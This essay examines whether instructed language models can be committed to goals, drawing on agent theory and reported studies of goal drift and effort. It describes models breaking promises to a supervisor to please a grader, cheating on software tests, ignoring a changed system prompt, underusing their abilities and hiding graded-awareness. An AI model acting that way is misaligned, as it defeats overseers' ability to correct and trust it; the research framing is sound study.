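A model can also learn a set of reasons without fully adopting them. After training on documents about the constitution, models answered differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what the model itself thinks.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need reasons that add no usable information and a task that takes real effort. For example, an agent could be asked to open 400 order records one at a time and compare each address with the shipping label. It would be able to check them all, but might check 40 and assume the rest were fine. Every prompt would include the full procedure, the seriousness of a mistake, and the fact that the orders were for a hospital. Only one version would give the hospital as the reason for checking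 every record. Another would include a neutral sentence of the same length, in case longer instructions are easier to notice. If agents given the reason still checked more records, extra information could not explain the difference.

Researchers should use several wordings of each version, since any single wording could have an odd effect. If 70 percent of runs finished the job when no reason was given, they would need about 290 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 80 percent when a reason was given. That many students would have been hard to recruit in 1988, but researchers can have an agent repeat a task as often as they can afford.

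A similar experiment could test whether reasons help during training. One model would learn from examples of good behavior with reasons, and another from the same examples with equally long comments that explain nothing. Both would then be tested on cases where the right action was obvious but interfered with their assigned goal, and on cases where they could work out the right action only by knowing the reason. If the model trained with reasons did better only in the second kind of case, that would suggest the reasons had helped by providing information.

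## Whether an instructed language model can be committed to a goal

Explaining a task can make a language model more committed to it only if models can be committed to anything. An instructed model, which receives its task in a prompt, can keep working for hours, but this doesn't show that it is committed, because a packer who is merely complying can do the same.

### Three positions

Locke and Latham wrote in 2002 that machines have no goals of their own, only those of their builders, which would mean that a language model can't be committed to a goal. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees because somebody wanted the room warm. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the more technical claim that today's agents still depend on outside instructions and can't maintain goals by themselves over long interactions.

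A model's goal comes from outside, but that doesn't rule out commitment, because the packer's target also came from her manager. The stronger argument against commitment is that the packer has needs and values of her own, which give her reasons to adopt or reject the target, while a machine has no needs or values.

On a functional view, commitment is a pattern of behavior in which an agent keeps pursuing its goal, resists distraction, and gives up only for a good reason. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) makes this measurable with a score for how strongly an agent's actions point toward a goal. The agent counts as committed if the score stays high from some point on and drops significantly only when the agent believes it has reached the goal or can't reach it. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes an engineering equivalent, in which software carries out a plan step by step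 unless something specific, such as new evidence or too much risk, triggers a review. Reviews are limited in this way because an agent that replans after every disturbance gets little done.

Others think that models merely comply, or play the part of a committed worker. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) considers it fairly clear that language models don't have beliefs or desires in the human sense, though it finds these concepts useful for designing agents. Models learn from text by and about determined people, so a model can write "I won't stop until I've checked every address" without being determined to do anything. People who hold this view can still accept that the model will check the addresses, just as an actor playing a waiter really carries plates to the table.

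The functional and role-play views may therefore lead to the same predictions about all of an agent's ordinary behavior. Their predictions are more likely to differ for cases where the agent's role no longer requires the goal, or where the agent thinks nobody is checking.

### When a committed agent may give up

Computer scientists needed a precise account of commitment long before language models existed, because they wanted to build agents that neither dropped their plans at random nor pursued them forever. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, proposed one in 1990. An agent has a persistent goal p if it wants p to become true, believes that p isn't true yet, and keeps the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. If G stands for having a goal and B for believing, the rule is:

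keep G(p) until B(p) or B(never p)

They also defined a relativized version, which depends on a reason, q:

keep G(p) until B(p) or B(never p) or B(not q)

Suppose the warehouse manager asks an agent to compare the addresses on 400 orders with their shipping labels, then cancels the request after the agent has checked 150. An agent with a plain persistent goal would carry on, because the job is neither finished nor impossible. But if it holds the goal only because the manager wants the job done, it will stop. Stopping is no more a sign of weak commitment than a packer putting down an order the customer has canceled.

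Whether an agent should stop depends largely on the exact reason. If the night supervisor complains that the checks are delaying shipments, the manager may still want them, so an agent working for the manager has no reason to stop yet. If the agent instead learns that the customer has canceled all 400 orders, the manager probably doesn't want the checks anymore, even though nobody has said so, and the agent can ask the manager to be sure.

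Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intentions as separate from beliefs and goals, which lets them define several kinds of commitment. The table applies three of them to the address checks:

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | If someone deletes the remaining records | If the manager cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Keeps trying | Keeps checking |
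| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | Stops | Keeps checking |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Stops | Stops, if the cancellation removes the goal |

The open-minded agent stops when the records are gone because Rao and Georgeff don't allow an agent to hold a goal it believes it can't achieve. For an assistant, open-minded commitment is the most sensible of the three if its goals follow the user's wishes.

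Rao and Georgeff also distinguish what an agent intends from what it merely expects. Someone who goes to the dentist for a filling may be sure it will hurt without intending the pain. Similarly, the agent may know that its checks delay the trucks without intending the delay, so it has no reason to interfere if the manager finds a way to send them on time anyway. Anyone inferring a model's goals from the results of its actions therefore needs to separate the results it intended from those it only expected.

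### Whether agents keep to their goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models for goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. Each model managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in it. The agent then received news articles and emails from staff and investors that supported the opposite goal, but none contained an instruction to switch. Like the night supervisor's complaint, these messages gave the agent no clear reason to think its assignment had ended.

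The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent puts into suitable stocks under such pressure than without it. An agent that goes from 80 percent to 60 percent scores 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, models told to maximize profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should completely ignore the other one. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a brief instruction, since few investors who ask for profits mean that nothing else matters.

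Arike and colleagues also gave agents a temporary goal to pursue before returning to their main one. In 240 of these runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in the stocks it bought, even after 64 steps on the temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. In general, the models were worse at selling the stocks they no longer needed than at buying the right new ones.

To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense sentences. The longer this went on, the more the agents failed to act on their goal afterwards. Filler text of the same length had much less effect. They concluded that agents drift mainly because they copy the pattern of their own earlier behavior, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not significant.

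If models tend to copy their earlier actions, steadiness under pressure is weak evidence of commitment, because a model that does this will look steadfast as long as its first few actions were correct. Returning to a goal after a detour is a better test, because the model has to stop repeating what it did during the detour.

Newer models do better on the simple test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated it with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found essentially no drift over 30 steps. They then had the newer models take over a portfolio in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Some of the others recognized the right goal but struggled to carry it out, which looks more like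 limited capability than a lack of commitment. Even continuing the drift could be an honest mistake, just as a packer who takes over a bench where nobody has been checking addresses may assume that this is how the warehouse works.

In another of their experiments, an agent maximized profits for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation, to ask for low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, and so did the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering.

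A researcher who measured only persistence would judge the models that kept pursuing profit to be the most committed. They failed by Cohen and Levesque's relativized definition, because they continued after the instruction that gave them a reason to pursue profit was gone. They may not have noticed the change, since nobody announced it. Menon and colleagues also point out that agents that strongly resist drift could be harder to correct.

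Current agents can stay on task for much longer. For *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built browser games in runs that lasted hours and typically took around a thousand calls to the model. When another model judged samples of their actions, nearly all still served the assigned game: 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 99.7 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1 percent for Kimi K3. In most of its lapses, Kimi K3 broke rules about how to work, for example by starting to code when asked only to plan.

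On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan in only 91.4 percent of sampled actions during the last quarter of the run, though every sampled action still served the goal. Most of the unplanned work was on features approved after it had made the plan. A committed agent should change its plan in such cases, but a reviewer who didn't know about the approvals might have called the change drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators have no accepted criterion for distinguishing such changes from drift. The relativized definition suggests checking whether the agent changed its plan because it had learned something about what the user wanted.

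These results are strong evidence that agents can keep a goal over long interactions. They are less informative about commitment, because nothing in the task tempted the agents to do something else. Staying on task also didn't guarantee good work. Kimi K3 rarely strayed from its assignment, but players much preferred the games made by the two GPT models.

### Effort, confidence and the option to refuse

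An agent can keep to its goal and still do the job halfheartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this separately from ability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the agent's average result, and R₀ is the result of choosing at random. R* is the predicted result if the agent used its abilities fully, estimated from separate tests of each part of the task.

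In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were imprecise. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 centimeters, and full use of the model's measuring skill is predicted to give 17. If its towers average 16.5 centimeters, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures badly could build shorter towers and still score 1 if it made full use of the skill it had.

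Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. They also seem to have resisted distraction fairly well. Both scored very high on a building task in which the researchers sometimes replaced an action with a random one or inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

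Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what it could do.

The gap between ability and performance resembles a lack of effort, but it could also come from a habit learned in training. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. Either a lack of effort or this habit would lead a model to take few measurements, so the test shows that the models weren't using all their ability, but not why.

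Confidence is harder to apply to a language model. A model can estimate its chance of success, but the estimate resembles self-efficacy only if it affects how hard or how long the model tries. Another task used by Everitt and colleagues could test this. In that task, a tower of blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Researchers could tell some copies of a model that most earlier attempts had succeeded and others that most had failed, then compare how often each group rebuilt the tower.

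An agent's confidence that it can reach a goal also affects how to interpret its giving up. Cohen and Levesque's account of commitment allows an agent to drop a goal it believes is impossible. If the address-checking agent quits after one attempt because it wrongly believes a damaged file is unreadable, it can still count as committed.

Language models mostly lack the option to refuse a goal. They do refuse some requests, but developers train them to accept ordinary ones, so an agent's agreement is about as weak a sign of commitment as a student volunteer's. In Barnard's terms, nearly every ordinary task falls within a model's zone of indifference. Researchers could follow Erez and let an agent decline tasks without penalty. Its acceptance would still be weak evidence of commitment if it accepted everything, or if it was no more likely to do poor work on the tasks it declined, when assigned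 them anyway, than on the others.

### Why a questionnaire is weak evidence

A researcher could also ask a model the four questions Klein and colleagues use to measure people's commitment. The model may give the answers expected of a helpful assistant whether or not it is about to skip parts of the task, because it has learned from text in which people describe their own commitment and its developers have trained it to be helpful. People may exaggerate too, but their answers are at least related to how well they perform.

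The best evidence for asking models about their goals comes from Arike and colleagues. At the end of some runs, they asked each model what its goal was. The models that had drifted most were also the most likely to name the wrong goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But each model could see its own trades in the conversation. Another model reading the same record could probably have guessed the goal too, so the answers may not reflect special knowledge of the model's own motives. A model could also know its goal without being determined to reach it.

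An agent's stated motives can change without its behavior improving. *MemeEconomy* (2026) compares the motives agents state with the choices they make, because language models often make up reasons afterwards. It looks, for example, for agents that admit their choices are harmful when there is little pressure, but keep making those choices without admitting the harm once their survival is at stake.

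A model may also answer to suit whoever it thinks is scoring the test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a model that chose what users wanted, which looks like loyalty to users, but its stated reason was that graders would reward the choice. The researchers picked this example deliberately, so it doesn't show how common such answers are. They also report that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 found internal signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. A questionnaire would not detect this unstated awareness.

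Questionnaires could still be useful if a model's answers predicted its behavior. Before a long task, researchers could ask a model how committed it is to the goal, then measure how thoroughly it works. A second model would read the same prompt and predict the result. If the first model's answers were no more accurate than this prediction, they would add no information beyond what the prompt already provides.

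### Whether a model has a prior aim

When the packer adopts a target of 50, she may be giving up a private goal of 45, and Hannan used such private goals to measure acceptance. Measuring a language model's acceptance this way requires the model to have an aim before it is assigned one. If it does, researchers can test what it does when the two aims conflict. Without a prior aim, the assigned goal has nothing to displace, and it is hard to see how commitment would differ from following the prompt.

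One candidate is the values that models acquire in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule that favored one value over another, then had them complete 12 tasks. For example, one rule required the agent to send out user records with names and other personal details intact, and the opposite rule required it to anonymize them. In some runs, the code comments included arguments against whichever rule the agent had.

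GPT-5 mini never broke the rule to keep personal details when the code had no comments arguing for privacy, but broke it almost every time when such comments were present. It hardly ever broke the rule to protect privacy, even when comments argued for more useful data. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave way more readily toward privacy than away from it, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. In another experiment, GPT-5 mini was told to save time by skipping a security check. Under pressure, it broke this rule in none of the ten runs on the first task, but in all ten by the ninth task.

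If these models had no leaning, equally strong arguments should have moved them equally in both directions. The asymmetry therefore suggests that training had given them something like preferences. Arike and colleagues had seen a hint of this among older models. The two more capable ones drifted furthest from profit and toward lower emissions, with scores above 0.9, and a lack of ability can't easily explain that drift.

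However, the arguments may not have been equally strong. Some comments in favor of privacy warned of heavy fines and said that sending out personal details was now forbidden. An agent could take such a comment as evidence that its employer had changed its mind. Breaking the original rule would then be consistent with relativized commitment, though the agent should probably have asked before acting on an unverified comment.

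Højmark and colleagues tested a different candidate goal, pleasing the grader. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it thinks the grader will reward. The two can't be told apart as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it. Both copies then took a test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish the job.

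The models came from different stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training:

| Broke the promise | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before reading any documents, the late model already broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing.

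Compared with the 87 percent, the 9 percent in the last column looks more like compliance than commitment, as with the woods workers, because the result depends so heavily on what someone else will reward. Alone, the 9 percent would look like strong commitment to a promise.

A fixed habit can't easily explain the result. Højmark and colleagues also used trivial matters of coding style, such as whether the grader or users preferred single quotation marks, and the late models tended to follow the grader's supposed preference in whichever direction the documents pointed. A model with a habit of using single quotation marks should keep using them whatever it believes about the grader. The tendency to follow the grader grew during training, while conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law produced little or no such trend. In gpt-oss-120b, further training that rewarded cheating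 on software tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model can have a prior aim in the functional sense. It is also a problem for Locke and Latham's claim that a machine's goals are those of its builders, because the late model broke its promise even when its documents stated that the builders wanted honesty. The model also changed its behavior to suit new information about who was scoring it, which a thermostat with a faulty sensor doesn't do. This weakens the possible reply that the model, like the thermostat, can fail to do what its owner wants without having wishes of its own.

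The evidence is limited mostly to short programming tasks, and the o3 results come from a single training run. The invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The o3 versions lacked safety training, so they may behave differently from models that people use.

The experiment suggests how to test a model for commitment rather than compliance. Researchers could teach an agent that the grader scores only speed, then have the manager ask it to check all 400 addresses carefully. An agent that rushed the job would be following the grader rather than the manager. If it checked every address, they could repeat the task, cancel the request halfway through, and see whether it stopped.
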